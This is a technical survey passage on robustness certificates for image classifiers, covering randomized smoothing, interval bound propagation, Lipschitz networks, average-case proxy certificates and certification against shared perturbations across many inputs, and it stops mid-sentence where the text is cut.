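# Robustness certificates for single inputs and systems that process sequences

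## What a certificate for one input says, and why it stops at one input

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's output for one given input stays the same under every change to that input up to a stated size. Researchers developed these proofs in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the model assigns them to another class. Many earlier defences relied on testing against known attacks, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show an image of an eight on which a standard attack with 200 search steps and 10 restarts failed to fool a digit classifier, yet an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the classifier read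 it as a two. A certificate covers every permitted change, including those that no attack has found.

Most of this research concerns classifiers that label one image at a time and treat each image independently. Many deployed systems instead process sequences. A monitoring system reads a stream of sensor values, an agent in a game acts on the results of its own moves, and a chatbot responds based on the earlier conversation. An attacker can spread changes over many steps and adjust them along the way. A proof about one input may be more or less useful for such systems, depending on what it covers.

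### The definition

Write f for the function that maps an input to a predicted class, x for the given input and r for a radius. The model is robust at x with radius r if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for a distance, usually measured with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The certified radius is the largest r for which a given method can prove the statement.

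The certified radius is often smaller than the true one. Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, distinguish complete verifiers, which determine exactly whether an input is robust if they have enough time, from incomplete ones, which solve an easier problem instead and never certify an input that isn't robust. Exact verification is NP-hard in general, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so much verification relies on incomplete methods. When an incomplete verifier returns no certificate, the input may still be robust.

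### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a model into a majority vote. It starts from any base classifier, which may be a neural network of any size. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier most often assigns to x after the addition of random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel. Earlier work had proved guarantees for this construction, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can support. If the base classifier assigns noisy copies of x to the top class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

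r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier answers "cat" on 99.1% of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph. After allowing for sampling error, p is at least 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so r is about 1.16. For a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

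The proof fixes a perturbation δ and finds the worst base classifier consistent with p. This is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, and for it the perturbation lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and one of size 1.0 lowers it to 0.63. At size 1.16 it reaches one half, and the vote can change. Someone who knows only p cannot prove a stronger guarantee, because the actual classifier might be the worst one.

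Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that the returned radius was wrong. The more certificates a system issues, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius r to about 3.8σ.

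Everyday predictions can use a procedure that needs fewer copies and abstains when the vote is close. The same paper points out that an adversary can exploit this by choosing a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius that leaves the top class barely ahead, which forces the procedure to abstain at a high rate. The system may then give no label, even though the certificate guarantees that the label will not flip.

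### Bound propagation

Bound propagation works on the network itself, without added noise. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, the midpoints μ of the intervals become Wμ + b, and the half-widths ρ become |W|ρ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the activation function is increasing, applying it to both limits gives the new limits. The usual activation function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

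Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output, which is the margin of class A over class B. Neuron 1 computes x₁ + x₂, neuron 2 computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, and the margin is the output of neuron 1 minus the output of neuron 2 minus 0.4. The given input is (0.6, 0.4), and the adversary may move each coordinate by up to r.

| | At the input itself | r = 0.1 | r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
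| Neuron 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Neuron 2 before the ReLU | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Neuron 2 after the ReLU | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Margin according to the intervals | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.8 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| Smallest margin the adversary can really reach | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At r = 0.1 the lowest possible margin is positive, so class A wins everywhere in the box and the input is certified. At r = 0.15 the interval extends below zero and the proof fails, even though no permitted change could alter the class. This happens because the method combines the lowest value of neuron 1 with the highest value of neuron 2, which would require x₁ to be both 0.45 and 0.75 at once. For this input, the intervals certify any radius below 0.125, half the true distance of 0.25.

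Neuron 2 shows another source of slack. Its interval includes both negative and positive values, so the ReLU may be on or off, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that an incomplete verifier then has to overestimate the set of possible outputs. The slack compounds in deep networks. Gowal and colleagues found that training can remove much of it, because a network trained with the interval limits in its objective adapts until those limits are fairly tight. Interval bound propagation was still at the core of the leading certified training methods in 2026.

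### Why the proof concerns a single input

One reason a certificate is tied to one input is that no single radius above zero can hold at every input, unless the classifier always gives the same answer. If a classifier assigns some images to class A and others to class B, its prediction must change somewhere on the straight line from an image of one class to an image of the other. Two inputs on either side of that change can be as close together as one likes and still get different predictions.

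In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) avoid this problem by letting the model abstain. They call a model globally robust if any two inputs within a distance ε of each other receive the same class, or at least one of them receives the extra output ⊥, meaning "no certified answer". The model now returns ⊥ in a strip at least ε wide between the classes.

Their construction gives each class score a Lipschitz constant K, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most Kd. The network also computes a score for ⊥, the option to abstain. For each rival class, it takes the rival's score and adds the most that the rival could rise and the leading class could fall within the chosen radius. The largest of these totals is the score of ⊥. Suppose the leading class scores 3, its only rival scores 1, and both constants are 1. For a radius of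 0.5, the score of ⊥ is 1 + (1 + 1) × 0.5 = 2, so the network returns the leading class with a certificate. For a radius of 1.5, the score of ⊥ is 4, so the network abstains. A network that answers only with a certificate of radius ε/2 is globally robust at ε. If it answers on two inputs at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so the leading class at the midpoint must match both answers.

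Global robustness covers every input, but the model has to refuse some of them. It still compares two possible versions of one input to a fixed function. It doesn't bound the combined effect of a hundred perturbed inputs in a row when the model's answers influence which inputs come next.

Computation is another reason certificates cover a single input. The probability p in randomized smoothing describes the noisy surroundings of one image. The box in interval bound propagation is centred on the given input. A local Lipschitz constant, which is often tighter than one for the whole input space, changes from point to point, so the verifier has to compute it again for each new input. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, report that smoothing requires 10,000 to 100,000 samples for each input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured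 about 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing with 10,000 samples on one graphics card, on the small images of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. At that speed, certifying every frame in a minute of video at 30 frames per second would take about seven hours.

A global Lipschitz constant avoids the repeated work because one calculation serves all inputs. But the obvious bound on it, the product of the constants of all layers, can be far too large. For one linear network with 110 layers, Delattre and Cao give a true constant of about 235 and a product of about 10 billion. Designers who use a global constant therefore build each layer with a constant of 1.

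The threat model, which states what the adversary may change and by how much, also comes from image classification. For photographs, a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance reasonably approximates "looks the same to a person". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position*, a critique of the field, that the literature focuses heavily on classifiers under such distances, and that the certificates are unlikely to cover a rotation or a shift of the image. Even switching from one norm to the other weakens them. By the paper's conversion, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels guards against a uniform change of only 0.0026 to all pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level. The problem is more basic for text because, as Delattre and Cao remark, there is no clear notion of a small change to a prompt.

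### Certified accuracy, and where it stands

Researchers summarise the certificates for a whole test set in one number. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least r. For n test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

(1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(x′) = yᵢ for all x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ r],

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise; in practice only the inputs for which the method finds a proof count. The test inputs are independent draws, so the average estimates the chance that a new draw from the same source will be both correct and certified.

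The rows below give the percentages for ℓ2 perturbations on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two rows for a diffusion denoiser are for a variant of smoothing in which an image-generation model removes the added noise before an ordinary classifier labels the result. Sun and colleagues use this variant as a baseline, and their own method uses a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image. The last row is from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which scaled a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to two billion parameters.

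| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 49 | 37 | – | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, no sampling | – | 22.4 | – | – |

The second row contains a zero because of the sampling ceiling. With 10,000 samples and σ = 0.5, no radius above about 1.6 is provable. Choosing the noise level for each image avoids this drop to zero, though the single level of 0.5 does slightly better up to a radius of 1.5. The Lipschitz network certifies fewer images at radius 1.0, but its certificates are deterministic, with no failure probability. It reaches 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14.

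Certified accuracy is far higher on easier data. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, Hu and colleagues report 81.7% at radius 36/255 using synthetic training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% at radius 1.25 on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

These percentages depend on the verifier and on chance in training, as well as on the robustness of the model. Maleki and colleagues applied two verifiers to the same MNIST network. The one that needed more computation certified 22% of the inputs, partly because it failed to converge on others; the two in combination certified 36%, against an upper limit of 48%. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. All had an accuracy of about 99.4%, but at one perturbation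 size the certified share of 100 test images averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They trained these networks without a certified training objective, and the spread may be smaller for networks built to be certifiable. Still, the spread they found is larger than the improvements that the eleven papers in their survey report.

Certified accuracy averaged over independent images does not determine how often every frame in a sequence is correct and certified. Suppose that 52.4% of individual frames are correct and certified. If frames succeeded or failed independently, all the frames in a run of ten would succeed about 0.2% of the time. If the frames of one clip always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 52.4%.

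### What a certificate leaves open

The definition compares f(x′) with f(x), not with the true label, so a wrong prediction can also have a certificate. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns one fixed class a probability of 0.75 whatever the input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would certify every input at a radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless. Certified accuracy screens out such cases because researchers know the labels of their test images, but a deployed system has no labels to check against.

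The same paper stresses that an input can receive a certificate even after someone has attacked it. Suppose an attacker moves a photograph of a cat by a distance of 1.0, into a region where the model answers "dog", and the altered photograph has a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate correctly guarantees that no further change smaller than 0.3 will alter the answer "dog", but the original photograph lies outside that radius. If the certified radius had been 1.0 or more, the original would have lain inside it and received the same label, so the attack could not have changed the answer. The certificate of a received input therefore protects the prediction only against an attacker whose budget is no larger than the certified radius, and nothing in the input reveals that budget. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certified radius learns where searching for adversarial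 examples would be pointless, and they recommend showing it only to trusted users.

They conclude that certificates may at present provide more "security theater" than security. This is a fair warning about how people present certificates, but not an objection to the mathematics. What a certificate states about one input is true within its threat model, and no amount of testing could establish it.

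### Five assumptions

The per-input certificate depends on five assumptions that hold almost automatically for separate test images, but a system that processes a sequence can violate any of them.

1. The function is fixed. In the definition, f(x) and f(x′) are values of one and the same function, so the model may not learn or remember anything between inputs in a way that changes its answers. This can fail even within smoothing research. Sun and colleagues point out that some earlier methods with input-dependent noise store regions around the inputs they have already seen, which makes a prediction depend on the earlier test cases.

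2. Each input has its own fixed budget. The adversary may use up to r on every input, and whatever it leaves unused is lost. The definition has no place for an adversary with a total budget who saves it for the inputs where it does the most damage.

3. A perturbation affects only the prediction on the input that it changes. In a system with memory, or one that reads overlapping stretches of a stream, a single altered value can enter many predictions.

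4. The adversary does not react to earlier outputs. For one prediction this costs nothing, because the proof covers every permitted perturbation, however the adversary came to choose it. Over several steps, a perturbation may depend on how the system responded to earlier random noise, and game-playing agents need an extended version of the smoothing proof for that reason.

5. Researchers count success one input at a time. Certified accuracy gives every test image the same weight, so a failure on one image takes nothing away from the others. In a flight or a long task, one wrong output can decide the result of everything that follows.

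## An image classifier that answers many separate queries

A service might use an image classifier to label photographs that strangers upload. The model is fixed and keeps no record of earlier images, and one photograph doesn't affect the next. The only difference from the single prediction in the definition is that the service makes thousands of predictions.

Deterministic certificates, such as those from bound propagation or a Lipschitz constant, don't weaken as the number of queries grows. If the proofs for 1,000 images are all correct, an adversary who alters every image within its certified radius can't change any label. Certifying all 1,000 takes 1,000 times as much computation as certifying one.

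However, deterministic methods are not always an option. Cullen and colleagues point out that bound propagation requires changes to training, restricts the choice of architecture and takes more time and memory as the model grows. Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, so certificates for large existing models are often based on sampling and can therefore be false.

### How false certificates add up

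Because smoothing only estimates p, the probability of the top class under noise, each certificate can overstate the radius with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If 1,000 independent queries each fail at that rate, the chance of at least one false certificate is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for 100 queries and practically 100% for 10,000, with ten false certificates expected among the 10,000.

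These figures are upper limits, since the true failure rate may be lower than α. A false certificate has a radius larger than the true p supports, but an attack inside that radius exists only if the network is nearly as bad as the worst classifier with the same p. Still, nobody can tell which of the 1,000 certificates is false.

The standard correction is the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total chance of failure over n queries to at most δ, the service runs each query at α = δ/n. For 1,000 queries and a total of 0.001, each query needs α = 0.000001. The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. It also holds against an adversary who picks each image after seeing all earlier answers, as long as the service draws new noise after the image arrives.

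If all N noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p is α^(1/N), so the number of copies needed to keep the same bound after the correction grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles that number, from 100,000 to 200,000. When the vote is split, the factor is closer to 2.4. If the service keeps using 100,000 copies instead, the largest provable radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and the radius of the cat photograph in the earlier example falls from 1.16 to 1.15.

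A service that runs indefinitely has no fixed n to divide δ by. It can instead allow the k-th query a failure chance of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these chances add up to less than δ for any number of queries. With δ = 0.001, the thousandth query's failure chance is about one in a billion, which requires three times the original number of copies.

### An attacker who submits the same image again

These bounds depend on fresh noise for each query, which also gives an attacker another chance with every submission. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can submit the same image any number of times. They call this attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier labels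 an image correctly with probability q, the probability that it does so N times in a row is q^N. A deterministic classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so resubmitting it doesn't help the attacker.

To measure the effect, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and split the results into groups, each of which served as one vote. They compared these votes with a deterministic version of smoothing that resets the random seed before every prediction, so it adds the same noise patterns each time. On a single attempt, the two versions are equally accurate on average. With more attempts, the randomized version became less accurate than the deterministic one for every group size, including the usual 100 copies.

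A perturbation of size 1.0 lies inside the cat photograph's certified radius but can lower p to 0.63. The certificate remains valid because it covers only the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, which still returns "cat". If the other 37% of the probability is on "dog", a real vote over 100 copies returns "dog" about 0.3% of the time. An attacker who submits the altered photograph 1,000 times has a more than 90% chance of getting "dog" at least once.

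Lucas and colleagues took the most common label in each group and left out the option to abstain, which changes the result considerably. At α = 0.001, the abstaining procedure gives a label only if at least 67 of the 100 copies agree. "Dog" reaches that number less than once in ten million attempts, but the procedure also abstains on the altered photograph about three times in four. An attacker who keeps trying therefore gets many abstentions but almost no wrong labels.

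The paper recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible. It also argues that the noise adds little protection even against an attacker who knows the model fully. With five or more copies per vote, the randomized and deterministic versions of smoothing resisted a standard gradient attack equally well. A defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model had 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with new noise each time.

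But a fixed seed invalidates the certificate, as the paper acknowledges. If attackers know the noise patterns, they can look for a perturbation that works against exactly those copies, and the theorem about random noise no longer applies. One attack failed to exploit this in a test, but a certificate is meant to replace such tests. For a service that needs a proof, new noise with abstention seems the better choice. Storing the answer to each image would only stop exact repeats, since an attacker can change one pixel by one brightness level and get a new draw of noise.

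### Certificates that hold on average

Running 100,000 copies per query, or even 2,000, is too slow for many services. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of these runs with a proxy certificate, a test that takes little compute. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it is marginal, meaning that it bounds the average error rate over random future inputs but does not cover any particular one.

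The error in question is a false approval. Let x be the clean image, x̃ the version that the system receives, and a(x̃) a variable that equals one if the proxy approves the prediction and zero if it abstains. The guarantee is

E[1[f(x̃) ≠ f(x)] · a(x̃)] ≤ τ for every choice of x̃ within distance r of x,

where τ is the tolerated rate, 5% in the main experiments. The expectation runs over the clean images, the calibration data and the noise. In words, at most 5% of future images on average both have their label flipped by the adversary and pass the test.

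The proxy itself is simple. It adds noise to the image once, passes the result through the network and approves if the network's confidence in the predicted class is above a threshold λ. Calibration sets λ before deployment:

1. Collect a few hundred clean, unlabelled images from the source that the system will serve, and keep them out of training.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate at radius r on each of them and note which ones it refuses.
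3. Add one random noise pattern to each image and record the network's confidence.
4. Choose the lowest λ at which the proxy approves sufficiently few of the refused images.

The full certificate is sound, so if it certifies the clean image at radius r, no perturbation of that size can change the label and approving the image does no harm. False approvals can therefore only come from images that the full certificate would not certify.

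The limit in step 4 has to be stricter than 5% because the adversary can also choose a perturbation that makes approval more likely. Under the smoothing formula, an approval rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ) on clean images can rise to at most τ after a perturbation of size r. This bound is a concave function of the clean rate, so it also holds for averages over many images. For r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the clean rate has to stay below about 2.7%. With 500 calibration images, the method adds one error for the unseen future image and divides by 501, so it allows at most 12 approvals of refused images. At r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, but the added error alone contributes 0.2%, so no threshold qualifies and the proxy approves nothing.

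The whole argument depends on the assumption in step 1 that the calibration images and the future clean image are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. The perturbed version of the future image does not have to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

The results below are for ImageNet with a standard ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5. The certified ratio is the percentage of images that receive a certificate, whether or not their label is correct. The last column gives the percentage of all images that passed the proxy but did not receive the full certificate.

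| Radius | Full certificate: ratio | Full certificate: certified accuracy | Proxy: ratio | Proxy: certified accuracy | Proxy: unsupported approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06 | 56.08 | 56.11 | 48.53 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 64.91 | 53.61 | 46.29 | 41.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 54.65 | 47.62 | 29.01 | 28.04 | 0.26 |

At radius 0.14, the full certificate takes 1,950 passes through the network and the proxy takes one. The label still comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total number of passes falls from 2,000 to 51, a factor of 39. The loss in coverage grows quickly with the radius, but calibrating with more noise patterns, up to 20,000 per calibration image, recovers part of it. With this calibration, the proxy approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75 on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, while the full certificate covered 59.8%.

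A system can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy abstains. This raises the ratio at radius 0.14 to 72.35% and takes an average of 829 passes per image. That is 2.29 percentage points above the full certificate's 70.06%, but the difference consists entirely of unsupported approvals, so it is not a gain in robustness.

The 5% limit is a share of all images, not of the approved ones, so the share of approvals without proof can be much higher. At radius 0.14, the full certificate did not support about one approval in 25. In a test on news articles, where the adversary could insert five tokens, the proxy approved 4.5% of the articles, including 3.3% that the full certificate had rejected. Nearly three quarters of the approvals therefore lacked proof, although the overall rate stayed within the limit. Some of those articles may still have been robust, since the full certificate also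 rejects some inputs for which no attack can change the label.

### What a 5% rate permits over 10,000 frames

Suppose a camera system uses such a proxy for 10,000 frames, about five and a half minutes of video at 30 frames per second. A tolerated rate of 5% allows 500 false approvals on average. The measured rate of 2.29% would give at most 229. Full certification with α = 0.001 would produce at most about ten false certificates on average.

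Consecutive frames look alike, so when the proxy wrongly approves one frame of a dark tunnel, it will probably approve the next one too. All 500 errors could therefore fall in one stretch of 17 seconds without changing the average. If errors were independent across frames, they would be scattered through the video, and a system that compared neighbouring frames could catch most of them. The bound also allows a system to be right throughout 19 videos and wrong on every frame of the twentieth. Calibration adds another shared source of error, because all frames use the same λ. The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can push the rate above 5% for as long as its threshold stays in use. In one experiment without perturbation, the measured rate was 5.79%.

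Drift removes the guarantee. A threshold calibrated on daytime images does not bound the error rate at night, when the network may remain confident on many images that the full certificate would not cover. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a few recent images and running the full certificate only on those. This works for a gradual change in the weather but is harder in a service under attack, because calibration needs clean images and some of the recent ones may already be perturbed.

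The paper also assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean images arrive, which a service open to the public can't rely on. The error rate may be well above 5% for rare classes, and an attacker can choose to submit images only from those classes. An attacker can also resubmit the same image, since each approval depends on one fresh noise draw. If the proxy approves some altered image 5% of the time, 20 submissions give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one approval. The paper lists dataset audits, monitoring and deciding whether to run a check that needs more computation as suitable uses, and for most of these the operator needs to know an average.

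### Noise levels tuned to each image

Smoothing normally uses one noise level σ for all images, although an image far from any class boundary could tolerate more noise and have a larger certified radius. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for the σ that maximises each input's certified radius. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet, without retraining the network. The time per ImageNet image rose from about 110 to 136 seconds.

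The proof of the certified radius compares two votes with the same noise level, one at x and one at x + δ. If the system chooses a new σ for x + δ, the second vote belongs to a different smoothed classifier, and the proof doesn't cover it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows how little σ can vary before the argument fails completely. On CIFAR-10, for p = 0.999, a guarantee at x cannot extend to an input whose noise level is below 95.3% of the level at x, however close the two inputs are. On ImageNet the threshold is 99.4%.

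The reason is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so random noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length close to 27.7, and noise with σ = 0.47 has a length close to 26.1. A base classifier could output "cat" if a noisy copy lies more than 26.6 away from a certain photograph and "dog" if it lies closer. With σ = 0.5, "cat" would receive 99.9% of the votes, for a certified radius of about 1.5, but with σ = 0.47, "dog" would receive about 95%. An invisible perturbation would then flip the label if it made the system choose the lower noise level. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but the value of p does not rule it out.

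Alfarra and colleagues recognise the problem and fix it by adding a memory. The system stores every input it has seen, along with its label and certified region, and checks each new input against them. If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its region until it fits inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different label but the two regions overlap, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer do. Any later input inside a certified region then receives that region's label, so the certificate is sound again.

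The certified radius also depends on the order in which inputs arrive. Suppose inputs A and B are 1.0 apart and have different labels, and smoothing gives A a radius of 0.7 and B a radius of 0.6. If A arrives first, its radius stays at 0.7 and B's is reduced to 0.3. If B arrives first, its radius stays at 0.6 and A's is reduced to 0.4. At a radius of 0.5, only the input that arrives first is certified. If the inputs were only 0.5 apart, the order would also affect their labels, because the second to arrive would fall inside the first one's region and take its label.

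This breaks the assumption that the function is fixed, and it allows a new attack. An attacker can submit an altered photograph early so that the memory stores a region with the wrong label, and a genuine photograph that later falls inside the region will receive that label. The certificate is still correct in the sense that every input in the region gets the same answer. Alfarra and colleagues note that the memory could in principle enforce radii of any size, though radii that are too large would reduce accuracy. Part of the guarantee therefore comes from the lookup rather than the network.

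None of this happened in their experiments. They found no overlap between certified regions with different labels on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the order of queries made no difference and the memory had no effect. They attribute this mainly to the large distances between images in high-dimensional data. That explanation fits a test set of unrelated photographs, but a video or a persistent attacker supplies many inputs that lie close together. The memory also grows with every query. A million ImageNet-sized images take about 150 gigabytes at one byte per value, and the system has to compare each new image with all of them.

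Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, analyse the same weakness and say that the memory achieves soundness but reduces performance. They instead use a small network that sets a noise level for each pixel based on the clean image x, and they keep those levels fixed for every perturbation of x. Their theorem then holds without a memory, because both votes in the comparison use the same noise.

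The theorem is correct, but it applies to a system that has access to the clean image. Researchers have that image when they work with a test set, but a deployed classifier receives only x + δ and has to choose the noise from that. If its network outputs a σ of 0.5 for the clean photograph and 0.4 for the altered one, the theorem describes a vote at 0.5, but the classifier takes its vote at 0.4. The paper's other two variants avoid this problem because they use one noise pattern for all images, either with less noise at the centre than at the edges or with levels learned from the whole dataset.

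Sun and colleagues use a method that works for the image as received. They prove that smoothing remains valid with input-dependent noise if the noise level is constant in a neighbourhood of each input. In their method, a smoothed model sets the level, so that choice can itself be certified. The method needs about 60% more computation at inference on CIFAR-10, but the system stores no images and its certificates don't depend on earlier inputs.

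## One perturbation shared by many inputs

Suppose someone sticks a small, nearly transparent mark on a camera lens. The mark alters every frame in the same way, and the attacker can't adapt it to what the camera sees next. Per-input certificates still hold for each frame, but the number of certified frames understates the classifier's robustness to this attack, because per-input certification allows for a mark tailored to each frame.

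Suppose a classifier returns the sign of a number, the inputs are +0.5 and −0.5, and the adversary may shift each input by at most 1. Flipping the first prediction takes a shift of −0.5 or lower, and flipping the second takes +0.5 or higher. The adversary can do either, so neither input has a certificate at that radius and certified accuracy is zero. But no single shift flips both predictions, so if the adversary has to use the same shift on both inputs, accuracy is at least one half.

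In symbols, worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation is

min over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ].

This is never smaller than certified accuracy at the same radius, which allows a different δ for each input.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the predictions on a large share of all inputs. Such perturbations exist for ordinary image classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports some that reduced the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%. Universal perturbations are easier to defend against than perturbations made for one image. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) reports that the universal perturbations that still fooled models trained on attacked images were clearly visible. Neither paper's defence came with a proof of robustness.

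### Linking copies of the network

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, compute a lower bound on worst-case accuracy for a batch of n images. Their method uses a more precise form of bound propagation than intervals, which replaces each uncertain ReLU with straight-line limits:

1. Make one copy of the network per image. Copy i receives xᵢ + δ, where xᵢ is a constant and δ is the same unknown in every copy.
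2. For each copy and each wrong class j, propagate linear limits through the network. The result is a lower limit aᵢⱼ·δ + bᵢⱼ on the margin of the true class over class j, valid for every δ with an ℓ∞ size up to ε.
3. Give each image a variable qᵢ that equals one if all its lower limits are positive at δ and zero otherwise.
4. Search for the δ that makes the average of the qᵢ as small as possible.

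A per-input verifier would stop after step 2 and insert the worst δ for each image separately, which gives bᵢⱼ − ε‖aᵢⱼ‖₁, where ‖aᵢⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. In the toy example, the margins are 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ. Each is −0.5 at its own worst shift, so the proof fails for both images. But at least one margin is positive at every shift, so the search, which keeps δ as a shared variable, returns one half.

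Step 4 is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver finds the exact minimum for the given limits. Since these limits never exceed the true margins, this minimum never exceeds the true worst-case accuracy.

On 100 MNIST images with ε = 8/255, the lower bound on accuracy for one small network rose from 52.3% with separate perturbations to 63.3% with a shared one. On CIFAR-10, the gains were three to four points at ε = 1/255. At 3/255, one network had a bound of 0% in both cases, so a single δ made the lower limits fail on all 100 images at once, though it may not fool the network. In another test, the bound for a normally trained network was 0.33%, while the best of three known attacks lowered its accuracy only from 99.03% to 98.62%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between 0.33% and 98.62%.

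The certificate covers only the images in the batch, but a lens mark also affects future frames. Zeng and colleagues extend it to new images from the same source by subtracting a margin for sampling error. The perturbation δ* that does the most damage across the whole source doesn't depend on which images are in the batch, so the certified share of the batch at δ* is probably close to the share in the source. The solver's minimum over all δ can't be higher than the batch's share at δ*, so subtracting the margin gives a probable lower bound for the source under any shared perturbation. For 90% confidence, their formula subtracts about 11.5 percentage points for a batch of 100 and 3.5 for a batch of 1,000. With 1,000 MNIST images and ε = 6/255, they conclude that accuracy on new images exceeds 84.73% under any shared perturbation. The images must be drawn independently, so 1,000 consecutive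 video frames would not be enough.

### Choosing the limits jointly

In this method, the verifier fixes the straight lines in step 2 before it considers the images together. Banerjee and Singh (2024) choose the lines jointly in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*. They call a property relational if it concerns several runs of the same network, as robustness to a shared perturbation does.

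For an uncertain ReLU with input z, the line αz is a valid lower limit for any slope α between 0 and 1. The slopes that best protect one image on its own may not be the best ones for showing that no shared δ flips two images. To show this, it is enough to find a weighted average of the two lower limits that never falls below zero, because then at least one of the two is not negative. With weights λ and 1 − λ, the smallest value of the average is

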